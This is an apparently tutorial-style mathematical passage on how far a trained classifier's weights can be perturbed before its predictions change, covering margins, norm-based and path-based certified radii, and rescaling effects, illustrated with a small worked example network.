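# How far a trained neural network's weights can change before its predictions do, and how sparsity and angles affect that distance

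## Weight perturbations, margins and the tolerable radius

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of stored numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights, but they often change afterwards. Engineers round, delete or approximate them to compress the network, further training shifts them, and attackers tamper with them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) adds two more causes, radiation upsets and analog hardware.

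A weight perturbation is a change added to a trained network's weights while the input stays fixed. Most small perturbations don't change a classifier's predictions, so an image of a cat is still labeled "cat". A large enough perturbation in some directions does change the label. How large it must be depends on how we measure size, which weights may change and how the weights encode the network's function, so much of the difficulty is in stating the question precisely.

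### Networks, scores and margins

The simplest case is a feed-forward classifier, which passes an input vector through a series of layers in order. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights. Every layer except the last then replaces negative entries with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU (rectified linear unit). With two layers this gives

$$h = \max(0, W_1 x), \qquad s = W_2 h,$$

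where $x$ is the input, $h$ is the hidden output and $s$ holds one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks also add constants, or biases, at each layer, but these change none of the definitions.

A unit consists of one row of $W_1$ and its ReLU. The unit is inactive for an input $x$ if the row's inner product with $x$ is zero or negative, which makes its output zero. The same unit may be active for another input. Activation sparsity means that many units are inactive for a given input. This differs from having many weights equal to zero.

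The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m = s_t - \max_{i \neq t} s_i,$$

with $t$ the correct class. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, use this definition, under which a positive margin means a correct prediction and a negative one an error.

A network small enough to work through by hand makes all this concrete. The example network has two inputs, four hidden units, two classes and no biases:

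$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\0.6&-0.8\\-0.6&0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the ReLU, the four units have values 0.8, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.8. After it, the hidden output is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), so the scores are 1.4 and 0. The first class is correct, so the margin is 1.4. Units 3 and 4 are inactive for this input, although $W_1$ contains no zeros. Unit 3 turns on only if its value before the ReLU rises by more than 0.6, and unit 4 only if its value rises by more than 0.8, so a small enough change to their rows of $W_1$ leaves both scores unchanged.

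### Measuring a weight change

Two norms do most of the work. For the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. The spectral norm is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. $A$ turns (1, 0) into a vector of length 3 and (0, 1) into one of length 4, and no vector of length 1 comes out longer than 4, so the spectral norm is 4. The Frobenius norm adds up all the movement in a matrix, while the spectral norm limits what the matrix can do to any single vector. The spectral norm is never the larger of the two, and they coincide when only one column (or one row) is nonzero.

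A cruder measure is the largest change to any single weight. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, by Weng, Zhao and colleagues, uses it, as does *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, by Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), which sets a separate limit for each layer. Evans and Tanner instead treat all the network's weights as one vector and measure the length of the change, which reduces to the Frobenius norm when only one layer changes.

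### The tolerable radius and the two ways to bound it

The tolerable radius is the largest size of weight perturbation, in a stated norm, within which no change alters the prediction. In symbols,

$$r^* = \sup\{\, r : m(W+\Delta) > 0 \ \text{ for every } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\| < r \,\}.$$

Requiring the margin to stay positive follows Weng and colleagues, and it means that a tie counts as a change.

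Suppose only the first layer of the example network can change. Subtracting 0.8 from the first weight of unit 1 and 0.6 from the first weight of unit 2 makes both units output zero for $x$. The other two units were already inactive, so the scores tie at 0. This is a breaking perturbation, a specific weight change that alters the prediction. Its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{0.64+0.36}=1.0$, so the tolerable radius is at most 1.0. No smaller first-layer change produces a tie, so the radius is exactly 1.0.

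The tolerable radius here depends on how ties are treated. Wurm breaks ties in favour of the class with the smallest index, and under that rule class 1 would keep its label at norm 1.0. To put class 2 strictly ahead, a perturbation has to switch on unit 3 or unit 4. The smallest one that does so lowers unit 1 by 0.7 and unit 2 by 0.6 and raises unit 3 by a little over 0.7, at a norm just above 1.16. The two norms differ because of a plateau on which every unit is inactive and both scores are zero.

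Which breaking perturbation is smaller also depends on the norm. Lowering the first weight of units 1 and 2 by 0.7 each and raising the first weight of unit 3 by 0.7 ties the scores at 0.1. No perturbation that changes every weight by less than 0.7 can produce a tie. This perturbation is therefore smaller than the first when measured by the largest change to any one weight, but its Frobenius norm, about 1.21, is larger.

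Nobody can try every perturbation of a large network, and the exact radius is usually too hard to compute. A guaranteed radius is a proven lower bound on the exact one, meaning a number $r$ such that no change smaller than $r$ alters the prediction. Weng and colleagues compute such a bound because they regard the exact calculation as intractable. Evans and Tanner obtain an exact minimum, but only for changes to a single layer and under conditions on the layers after it. They use a looser bound for other cases.

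So the evidence about a real network's tolerable radius tends to combine a lower bound from a proof with an upper bound from a perturbation that changes a prediction. If a proof gives 0.4 and a search finds such a perturbation of size 3, the radius is between 0.4 and 3. When the gap is wide, either bound may be loose. A search that finds no such perturbation doesn't establish a lower bound, because it may not have covered the directions in which predictions change.

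The distance also depends on which layers are allowed to change. Evans and Tanner prove that freeing more layers never increases the total change needed for a given change in output, because the extra layers can be left alone. In the example network, freeing both layers reduces the change needed. With only the second layer free, subtracting 0.7 × (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) from its first row and adding the same amount to its second ties the scores at 0.7. This change has a norm of about 0.99, the smallest possible for that layer. With both layers free, subtracting 0.6 from the first weight of unit 2 switches that unit off, and moving 0.5 from the first entry of the top output row to the entry beneath it then ties the scores at 0.4. The combined norm is about 0.93, less than either layer needs alone.

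### One input or many, worst case or chance, weights or inputs

For a second input, (0, 1), the example network's hidden output is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and its scores are 0.6 and 0.8. If class 2 is correct, the margin is only 0.2. Raising unit 1 and lowering unit 3 by 0.1 each produces a tie at a Frobenius norm of about 0.14. A radius that protects both inputs is therefore about 0.14, although the first input can tolerate a change seven times as large. The input with the smallest radius sets the radius for a whole dataset. A test set of thousands of images usually contains a few with very small margins, so its radius is likely to be tiny. The share of inputs that keep their labels under a perturbation of a given size is often more informative.

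An attacker may instead want to change some predictions while preserving others. Weng and colleagues describe fault-injection attacks that slightly alter one layer to force chosen images into a wrong class while other images keep their labels. Evans and Tanner pose a strict version in which the outputs for all other inputs must stay exactly the same. These constraints cannot make the required change smaller, so a radius calculated without them is the cautious figure.

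The tolerable radius is also a worst-case quantity, set by the most damaging direction of change even if every other direction is harmless. In the example network the input's second entry is zero, so the second column of $W_1$ could change by a million without affecting the scores for $x$. A first-layer change of norm exactly 1.0 produces a tie in only one direction, and a random change of that size has essentially no chance of pointing that way. Tsai and colleagues also distinguish their worst-case analysis from earlier work on generalization, which used random weight changes. Which analysis is relevant depends on what causes the change. The worst case is relevant to tampering but hardly to thermal noise, and rounding is neither random nor malicious.

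Changing a network's weights is a different problem from changing its inputs, which is the subject of the much larger literature on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network). Weng and colleagues point out that weight changes in several layers interact. In the simplest case, a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. Adding $d$ to the input gives $ba(x+d)$, where $d$ appears only once, multiplied by known constants. Adding $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the weights gives $(b+\beta)(a+\alpha)x$, which contains the product $\alpha\beta$ of two unknowns.

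Wurm shows that this product makes the question about weights hard even for networks without any nonlinearity. The standard questions about inputs have efficient algorithms for these networks, but the corresponding question about weights is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even when each weight may move only within a narrow interval. This result concerns the worst case when several layers can change at once. If only one layer can change, the product disappears and the problem is easy again, which partly explains why so many results treat one layer at a time.

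### Why an absolute radius can mislead

For any positive number $c$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$. Multiplying the input to a ReLU by ten therefore multiplies its output by ten, and the next layer can undo this by dividing by ten.

Multiplying $W_1$ in the example network by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 changes the hidden output for $x$ to (8, 6, 0, 0) but leaves the scores at 1.4 and 0. The scores for every other input also stay the same, so the two networks compute the same function. But adding $10\Delta$ to the rescaled first layer gives $10(W_1+\Delta)$, which has the same effect on the scores as adding $\Delta$ to the original. Every breaking perturbation of the first layer therefore has a counterpart ten times as large, and the layer's tolerable radius goes from 1.0 to 10. By the same reasoning, the second layer's radius falls from 0.99 to 0.099. A factor of 1,000 would raise the first-layer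 radius to 1,000 without making the function any more robust.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry to challenge the popular idea that a network does better on new data if training ends in a flat minimum, a point around which the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stays low over a wide region of weights. A common test for flatness looks for the highest loss within a ball of fixed radius around the trained weights. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its norm equals that radius and enlarge the second to compensate. The ball then contains the point where the first layer is zero and the network gives every input the same output. This rescaling turns a flat minimum into a sharp one without changing the network's function or its performance on new data.

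They concluded that flatness needs a definition tied to the way a network represents its function, not that it is meaningless. Similarly, an absolute radius of 10 for the rescaled first layer is correct and would hold against any attack on that layer. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, argues more generally that a robustness certificate can depend on the parameterization and still be valid. But a larger absolute radius does not by itself show that one network or layer is more robust than another.

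The usual remedy is to measure the relative perturbation, which is the size of a layer's weight change divided by the size of that layer's weights. $W_1$ has Frobenius norm 2, so its radius of 1.0 is a relative radius of 0.5. After the rescaling, the relative radius is 10/20, which is still 0.5. *Adaptive* measures of sharpness use a similar idea. *ASAM* (2021), which introduced one such measure for use in training, adapts the region of allowed changes to the scale of the weights. Relative size also suits some of the physical causes of weight changes. If an engineer rounds weights to a fixed number of bits, with steps proportional to the largest weight in the layer, the rounding error scales with the layer's weights.

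Margins also depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying only $W_2$ by 10 raises the margin from 1.4 to 14, but it changes no label for any input and leaves the first layer's radius at 1.0. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) describes a related weakness in adaptive sharpness, which remains sensitive to the scale of the classifier because it measures changes in the loss. A radius based on changes in the predicted label does not have that particular problem.

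Using relative size does not fully solve the problem. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) considers rescaling each unit by its own factor. If we multiply the incoming weights of unit 4 by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the function stays the same. The smallest change to the first layer that alters the prediction still has norm 1.0 and acts through units 1 and 2, but the layer's norm is now about 100. Opazo notes that adding the same vector to every output row raises all scores by the same amount, which changes the norm of $W_2$ but no prediction or margin. The four versions of the example network in the table agree on the label and margin for every input. All radii are in the Frobenius norm, for $x$ = (1, 0), with only one layer changed at a time.

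| Version of the example network | First layer: absolute radius | First layer: relative radius | Second layer: absolute radius | Second layer: relative radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| First layer × 10, second ÷ 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.099 | 0.495 |
| Unit 4: incoming × 100, outgoing ÷ 100 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) added to both output rows | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.033 |

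Opazo removes the ambiguity in the last row by subtracting the average output row from each output row before measuring. The problem in the third row is harder to fix. The relative radius there is as small as 0.01 only because of one oversized unit that does nothing for this input. With ordinary layer norms, relative size corrects for the scale of a whole layer but not for differences in scale within it. Gonon and colleagues avoid this problem with a bound built from products of weights along paths through the network, which this kind of rescaling doesn't change.

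## Deriving a guaranteed radius from margins and layer norms

To guarantee a radius, we need to know how far the scores can move before the label changes and how far a weight change of a given size can move them. The margin gives the first distance almost exactly. The second is harder to determine, and most of the looseness in the guaranteed radius comes from it.

### From the margin to a radius

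Suppose a weight perturbation moves the scores from $s$ to $s'$. The label changes only if the score of some other class $i$ reaches that of the correct class $t$, so the gap $s_t - s_i$ must shrink from at least $m$ to zero. This gap is the inner product of the score vector with a vector of length $\sqrt2$ that has 1 in position $t$, −1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap therefore changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\|s'-s\|$, and the label stays the same if this bound is less than $m$.

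The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for the worst case, in which the correct score falls and its rival rises by the same amount. In the example network, the smallest change to the score vector that makes the scores 1.4 and 0 equal moves both to 0.7, a distance of $1.4/\sqrt2 \approx 0.99$.

Now let $L$ be a parameter-space Lipschitz constant, a number such that $\|s'-s\| \le L\,\|\Delta\|$ for every weight change $\Delta$ under consideration. Combining the two inequalities gives the basic rule:

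$$\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\Delta\|_2 < m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the prediction does not change.}$$

The guaranteed radius is therefore $m/(\sqrt2 L)$. Evans and Tanner prove this as a theorem for any $p$-norm, with $2^{(p-1)/p}$ in place of $\sqrt2$. This factor is 1 when we add up absolute changes ($p=1$) and approaches 2 as $p$ grows. They adapted the argument from an earlier result about changes to inputs. The theorem holds for any architecture because $L$ contains everything specific to the network.

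When only the last layer changes, $L = \|h\|$, because adding $\Delta$ to $W_2$ moves the scores by $\Delta h$, whose length is at most $\|\Delta\|\,\|h\|$. In the example network, $\|h\| = 1$ and the rule gives a radius of 0.99, which is exact for that layer.

A change $\Delta$ to the first layer's weights moves the values before the ReLU by at most $\|\Delta\|\,\|x\|$. The ReLU cannot increase the distance between two vectors, and $W_2$ multiplies that distance by at most its spectral norm, so $L = \|W_2\|_2\,\|x\|$. In the example network, $\|W_2\|_2 = \sqrt2$ and $\|x\| = 1$, so the guaranteed radius is $1.4/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2) = 0.7$, while the exact radius is 1.0.

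The missing 0.3 comes from the inactive units. The margin falls as fast as the bound allows only if a perturbation lowers units 1 and 2 while raising units 3 and 4 equally, but small increases to units 3 and 4 have no effect because those units are inactive.

### A constant that holds throughout the ball

The theorem takes $L$ as given, but no finite $L$ holds over all weights when several layers of a network change. In the earlier two-weight network with output $bax$, if $x=1$, adding 0.01 to $a$ changes the output by 0.01 when $b=1$ and by 10 when $b=1{,}000$. Since $b$ can be arbitrarily large, the output change per unit of weight change has no upper bound.

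The rule needs a constant $L(r)$ that holds for every change of size up to $r$. The radius $r$ is guaranteed if $\sqrt2\,L(r)\,r < m$. Because $L(r)$ usually grows with $r$, finding the largest radius this rule guarantees means solving an inequality in which the constant also depends on $r$.

Evans and Tanner estimate $L$ for trained networks by measuring sensitivity at the trained weights alone. They compute the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every weight. This norm is the greatest rate at which an infinitesimal weight change can move the scores. They use power iteration, which finds the largest stretch by repeatedly applying the matrix and its transpose to a random starting vector, without storing a matrix with millions of columns. For one image and a ResNet18 (an 18-layer image classifier), they obtained a value of about 564 with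 a margin of 2.55, which gives a radius of about 0.0032. They describe the resulting limit as provable under their assumptions, but those assumptions include the estimated constant. Without a bound on the Jacobian across the rest of the ball, 0.0032 is an estimate of a guaranteed radius and could be too high.

This goes wrong in the example network if the weight from unit 3 to class 2 is 100 instead of 1. Unit 3 outputs zero for $x$, so the scores stay at 1.4 and 0, and the Jacobian with respect to the first layer also stays the same. Its spectral norm is still $\sqrt2$, which gives an estimated radius of 0.7. Yet raising the first weight of unit 3 by 0.614 makes the unit output 0.014, which the last layer multiplies by 100, and the scores tie at 1.4. The estimate is therefore slightly too high. The spectral norm of the altered $W_2$, just over 100, does give a valid constant, but the guaranteed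 radius is then only 0.0099, about sixty times smaller than the change that produced the tie.

### Following the error through the layers

The layers' spectral norms give a constant that is valid over a whole ball, however many layers change. Take a network with $d$ layers and no biases. Let $U_i$ be the change to $W_i$, and let $h_i$ and $h_i'$ be the outputs of layer $i$ before and after the perturbation, with $h_0 = h_0' = x$. Before the ReLU, the difference at layer $i$ is

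$$(W_i+U_i)h_{i-1}' - W_i h_{i-1} = W_i\,(h_{i-1}'-h_{i-1}) + U_i\,h_{i-1}'.$$

The first term is the error from earlier layers, passed through the original weights. The second is new error from this layer's own change. Write $\sigma_i$ for the spectral norm of $W_i$, $u_i$ for that of $U_i$, and $e_i$ for the length of $h_i'-h_i$. Since the ReLU does not increase distances,

$$e_i \le \sigma_i\,e_{i-1} + u_i\,\|h_{i-1}'\|.$$

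The perturbed layer $j$ stretches its input by at most $\sigma_j+u_j$, so $\|h'_{i-1}\|$ is at most $\|x\|$ times the product of these factors over the earlier layers. Substituting this and working upwards from the first layer, where $e_0=0$, makes the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\|s'-s\| \le \|x\|\Big[\prod_{i=1}^d(\sigma_i+u_i)-\prod_{i=1}^d\sigma_i\Big] = \|x\|\prod_{i=1}^d\sigma_i\,\Big[\prod_{i=1}^d(1+\rho_i)-1\Big].$$

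Here $\rho_i = u_i/\sigma_i$ is the relative perturbation of layer $i$, measured in the spectral norm. The prediction cannot change if $\sqrt2$ times the right-hand side is below the margin. Fixed biases cancel from the difference but add a term to the bound on $\|h'_{i-1}\|$.

Both layers of the example network have spectral norm $\sqrt2$. If each may change by a spectral norm of up to $\delta$, the condition is

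$$\sqrt2\,\big[(\sqrt2+\delta)^2-2\big] < 1.4,$$

which holds for $\delta$ below 0.315, a relative change of about 22% in each layer.

This calculation assumes the hidden output could have length up to $\sqrt2$, the maximum $W_1$ can produce from an input of length 1. Running the network once gives its actual length, which is 1. After the perturbation its length is at most $1+\delta$, so the scores move by at most $\sqrt2\,\delta + \delta(1+\delta)$. Requiring $\sqrt2$ times this bound to be below 1.4 raises the guaranteed radius to 0.357. In a deeper network, the same improvement goes layer by layer, replacing $\|h_{i-1}'\|$ with the measured $\|h_{i-1}\|$ plus the error bound $e_{i-1}$.

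The exact radius under this measure is 0.707. While units 3 and 4 stay off, the first layer contributes a gap of $h_1'+h_2'$ between the scores, which is at least the length of the hidden output. A second-layer change of norm $\delta$ can reduce the gap by at most $\sqrt2\,\delta$ times that length, so $\delta$ must reach $1/\sqrt2$ to close it. Turning on unit 3 uses more than 0.6 of the first layer's allowance and leaves too little to help close the gap. The two-layer breaking perturbation from the previous section, with layer norms of 0.6 and 0.707, attains this limit. The two guarantees are therefore a little under half and almost exactly half of the true radius.

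We can also state these results in the Euclidean norm of all the weights together, the norm used in the basic rule. If the total change has norm $r$, the product bound is largest when both layers change by the same amount, and the output then changes by at most $2r+r^2/2$. This gives $L(r) = 2 + r/2$, which grows with the ball's radius, and a guaranteed radius of 0.445. Using the measured hidden norm raises the guaranteed radius to 0.50. The Jacobian at the trained weights has spectral norm $\sqrt3$, which gives an estimate of 0.57. A perturbation of norm about 0.93 can change the prediction, so the estimate happens to be safe for this network and input, but its calculation doesn't guarantee that.

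### The perturbation lemma and the cost of depth

The layer-product bound is closely related to a lemma that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved for a different purpose. They wanted to bound how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. For inputs of length at most $B$, the lemma gives

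$$\|s'-s\| \le e\,B\,\prod_{i=1}^d\sigma_i\,\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{u_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad\text{provided } u_i\le\frac{\sigma_i}{d}\ \text{ for every layer.}$$

This result follows from the product form. Since $1+\rho\le e^\rho$, the bracket $\prod(1+\rho_i)-1$ is at most $e^S-1$, where $S$ is the sum of the relative changes. The condition on each layer keeps $S$ at most 1, so $e^S-1$ is at most $(e-1)S$, which is less than $eS$. Without the condition, the product can exceed any fixed multiple of the sum.

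The lemma's sum is easier to handle in a proof, but the product is better for calculating a particular network's radius. For equal changes to both layers of the example network, the sum guarantees 0.129, less than half of the 0.315 from the product. If only one input matters, its length, $\|x\|$, can also replace $B$, the bound on all inputs. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) gives a version of this kind for the gap between two classes. If an attacker can move the input by up to $\epsilon$, the length becomes $\|x\|+\epsilon$.

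Depth enters in two ways. The product of spectral norms can grow exponentially: ten layers with a norm of 2 multiply to 1,024. Neyshabur and colleagues note that this growth disappears if the norms are close to 1. But larger weights usually raise the margin too, so the size of the product alone doesn't determine the radius. What counts is the ratio

$$c = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\|x\|\prod_i\sigma_i}.$$

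If every layer changes by the same relative amount $\rho$, the guarantee covers $\rho$ up to $(1+c)^{1/d}-1$. The score vector can't be longer than $\|x\|\prod\sigma_i$, and the margin can't exceed $\sqrt2$ times the length of the score vector, so $c$ is at most 1. The method therefore can't certify a relative change above $2^{1/d}-1$ per layer, which is 41% for two layers, 7.2% for ten and 1.4% for fifty. This limit falls roughly as $1/d$ even if every spectral norm equals 1.

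Real networks are likely to fall well short of it. The ratio $c$ reaches 1 only if the signal follows the direction of greatest stretch in every layer. Suppose that each of ten layers, all with spectral norm 1, halves the length of the vector it receives, and that the final scores are equal and opposite. Then $c$ is 1/1,024 and the guaranteed relative change is about 0.01% per layer. Using measured hidden norms raises this to about 0.05%. The improvement is no larger because the calculation must still allow for the nine later layers passing on an error from the first layer at full strength, even though each of them halves the signal.

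Evans and Tanner found a much smaller gap than this worst case suggests. They trained a ten-layer network without nonlinearities to sort points in the plane into four classes, then retrained one layer at a time until one training point changed class. The required changes never fell below the theoretical bound, and the two followed much the same trend from layer to layer. Their constant for a change in layer $N$ was the length of that layer's input times the spectral norm of the product of all later matrices. That norm can be far smaller than the product of the matrices' separate norms, because one matrix may shrink the directions that another stretches.

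That shortcut no longer proves a bound when there are ReLUs between the later layers. For example, one layer might turn a number $z$ into $(z,-z)$ and the next might add the two entries. The product of the two matrices is zero, so without a ReLU the output is always zero, but with a ReLU in between, the output is $|z|$. The product of the separate norms still bounds this output, while the norm of the product, which is zero, does not. The close agreement in the linear experiment is therefore weak evidence about how tight a valid bound would be for an ordinary deep network.

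The spectral norm has an advantage when the perturbation is random. Independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$ on each weight of a 1,000 × 1,000 layer has a Frobenius norm of about $1{,}000\,\tau$. For ten such layers, the inequality that Neyshabur and colleagues use bounds the noise's spectral norm by about $146\,\tau$ in every layer, with probability at least one half. A limit on the spectral norm therefore allows much larger random noise than the same limit on the Frobenius norm. The permitted noise is still small. If all ten layers have spectral norm 1 and the input has length 1, their formula allows a standard deviation of about 0.00002 per weight if every score is to stay within 0.25 of its original value. Typical entries in a random matrix of that size and norm are around 0.016.

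### Bounds on individual weights

Rounding and some hardware faults can move each weight only by a limited amount. Converting that limit into a limit on the spectral norm can give a very loose guarantee. For example, raising every weight in a 1,000 × 1,000 layer by 0.001 produces a change with a spectral norm of 1. Tsai and colleagues and Weng and colleagues instead work directly with the largest change to any single weight. In the table, $\epsilon$ is that largest change, and the same limit applies to both layers when both change. The last row gives the path-based bound of Gonon and colleagues for the same set of changes.

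| Method | Measure of size | First layer: guaranteed | First layer: exact | Both layers: guaranteed | Both layers: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | Spectral norm per layer | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.315 | 0.707 |
| Product, with measured hidden norm | Spectral norm per layer | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.357 | 0.707 |
| Lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues | Spectral norm per layer | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.129 | 0.707 |
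| Tsai and colleagues | Largest single change $\epsilon$ | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.186 | 0.5 |
| Weng and colleagues | Largest single change $\epsilon$ | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.243 | 0.5 |
| Gonon and colleagues | Largest single change $\epsilon$ | 0.175 | 0.7 | 0.069 | 0.5 |

Because the norms differ, each guarantee is best compared with the exact radius in its own norm.

Tsai and colleagues bound the change in the gap between two chosen classes' scores instead of the change in the whole score vector. Suppose only the weights in layer $N$ change, each by at most $\epsilon$, and layer $N$ isn't the last. Each unit in that layer then changes by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. Every later hidden layer multiplies the largest change by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights. At the output, the gap between classes $t$ and $i$ changes by at most the resulting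 bound times the sum of the absolute differences between their two rows of weights. In the example network, the inputs sum to 1 and the row differences are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the gap changes by at most $4\epsilon$. The original gap is 1.4, so the guaranteed radius is $1.4/4 = 0.35$, half the exact radius of 0.7.

Their bound adds one such error term per layer if all the layers change. The terms for later layers use hidden values enlarged by moving every earlier weight in the direction that increases them. For the two layers of the example network, the total is $4\epsilon + 2\epsilon(1.4+2\epsilon)$, which stays below the margin for $\epsilon$ up to 0.186.

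The result requires only that the activation function be non-negative and non-decreasing and not increase distances, which the ReLU satisfies, and it extends to convolutional networks. The formula also takes little computation, since it needs only sums of absolute weights and the hidden values from running the network. Tsai and colleagues designed it to be simple enough to include in a training loss. They call the analysis tight, while Evans and Tanner call the bounds pessimistic. Both descriptions have some basis. If only the last layer of the example network changes, the formula gives 0.5, which is exact. With more layers, the row sums multiply, and Tsai and colleagues say that the error surges through the layers, so only small perturbations are practical.

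Weng and colleagues get closer by calculating, for a ball of given radius $\epsilon$, the lowest value $l$ and highest value $u$ that each unit can have before its ReLU. A unit that stays positive acts as a linear function, and one that stays negative outputs zero. If $l<0<u$, they enclose the unit's ReLU between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper one meets the ReLU at $l$ and $u$.

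Replacing every ReLU with these lines gives lower and upper bounds on each score that are linear in the changed weights, so their extreme values have a simple formula. If the minimum of the correct class's lower bound exceeds the maximum of every other class's upper bound, $\epsilon$ is safe. A bisection search then finds the largest $\epsilon$ that passes this test.

When only the first layer of the example network changes, no unit can cross zero while $\epsilon$ is below 0.6, so the calculation is exact and gives a margin of at least $1.4-2\epsilon$. Beyond 0.6, units 2 and 3 can cross zero and the straight lines become approximations. The search stops at 0.67, close to the exact value of 0.7. Most of the advantage over Tsai and colleagues comes from units 3 and 4, which the row-sum formula includes in full although they are off.

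When several layers change, Weng and colleagues combine these limits with interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each hidden value and passes the ranges forward. For the two layers of the example network, this gives a guaranteed radius of 0.243, while the exact radius is 0.5. Much of the gap arises because the method bounds the two scores separately, although both depend on the same hidden values. The lowest score for class 1 assumes small outputs from units 1 and 2, while the highest score for class 2 assumes large outputs from the same units.

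Weng and colleagues state their theorem for fully connected ReLU networks and say that it extends to convolutions and other activation functions. When only one layer changes, the theorem also covers other norms, applied separately to each row of the weight matrix. The method requires a lot of computation because every bisection step needs new bounds for every input. Tsai and colleagues object to this amount of computation and to the complexity of the bound, which makes it hard to analyse.

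### A bound that follows paths

Rescaling a single unit, which distorted the relative radius earlier, can also make all of these guarantees far smaller. Scaling up unit 4 by 100, as in the previous section, raises the spectral norm of $W_1$ to about 100 and cuts the two-layer guarantee based on the product of norms from 0.315 to about 0.01. The guarantee based on the measured hidden norm stays at 0.357, because unit 4 is inactive for $x$ and the hidden norm is still 1. But scaling the same unit the other way makes $W_2$ large, which shrinks the guarantee even when it uses the measured hidden norm.

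Gonon and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the network through its paths. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to one output, and its value, which rescaling doesn't change, is the product of the weights along it. For a network without biases, each score is the sum, over all paths to that output whose hidden units are active, of the path's value times the input at its start. If a perturbation leaves every unit's state unchanged, the total change in the scores is therefore at most the largest input entry times the total change in path values. Their theorem extends this to perturbations that turn units on or off:

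$$\|s'-s\|_1 \le \max(\|x\|_\infty, 1)\;\|\Phi(W)-\Phi(W')\|_1,$$

where $\Phi$ lists the values of all the paths, $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values and $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute input entry. The sum on the left is at least as large as the change in any gap between two classes. The prediction is therefore safe whenever the right-hand side is below the margin, with no factor of $\sqrt2$.

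The theorem requires that no weight change sign, although weights may become zero. Without this condition, the result is false. For example, a network with one hidden unit and weights 1 and 1 outputs 1 for the input 1. If both weights become −1, the path's value is still their product, 1, but the unit is now off and the output is 0. Pruning (setting weights to zero) and ordinary rounding satisfy this condition, as does any change smaller in magnitude than the smallest nonzero weight.

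A large network has too many paths to list. With 1,000 inputs, nine hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs, there are about $10^{31}$ of them. But we can compute the path norm, the sum of their absolute values, by running the network once. In the simple fully connected case, we replace every weight by its absolute value, feed in a vector of ones and add up the outputs. Gonon and colleagues timed the path-norm calculation for a ResNet18 at 15 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor. If every path shrinks or keeps its size, as in pruning and rounding towards zero, the distance between two networks is the difference between their path norms. For other changes, Gonon and colleagues give an upper bound based on weights rescaled to a standard form.

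Rounding every first-layer weight of the example network towards zero, to a multiple of 0.25, turns 0.8 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.5. The path norm falls by 0.6, from 5.6 to 5.0. This is less than the margin of 1.4, so the label cannot change. The margin actually falls only to 1.25. Deleting all four first-layer weights of size 0.6 lowers the path norm by 2.4, which exceeds the margin, so the bound no longer guarantees the label. The label still does not change, with scores of 0.8 and 0. The bound is loose here because it includes paths through inactive units and treats the second input, which is zero, as though it were 1.

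For some changes the path bound is exact. Setting the first weights of units 1 and 2 to zero changes the path values by $0.8+0.6=1.4$, which equals the margin, and produces a tie. Gonon and colleagues prove that every architecture they cover has some weights and input for which the bound is exact. Their framework includes pooling and the skip connections of residual networks but not attention, so it doesn't apply to transformers.

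The path bound applies to a particular altered network and doesn't directly give a radius in the weights. To get a radius, we have to find the largest change in path values over a ball of weight changes, which makes the result depend on scale again. For the example network, computing this worst case exactly gives a radius of 0.069. Gonon and colleagues' general conversion, which uses only the depth, the width and a limit on the row sums, gives 0.021. The path bound is therefore better suited to checking a given compressed network than to covering every change up to a certain size.

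## Calculating the smallest weight change that alters a prediction

In the example network, the layer norms guarantee that the prediction stays the same if the first layer's weights change by less than 0.7. The size of any change that does alter the prediction shows how far below the true limit 0.7 could be. When only one layer changes, a formula can sometimes give the smallest change that alters the prediction, without a search.

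### The last layer

Let $h$ be the last layer's input. A change $\Delta$ to that layer's weights brings the correct class $t$ level with a rival $i$ when

$$(e_t-e_i)^\top\Delta h=-(s_t-s_i),$$

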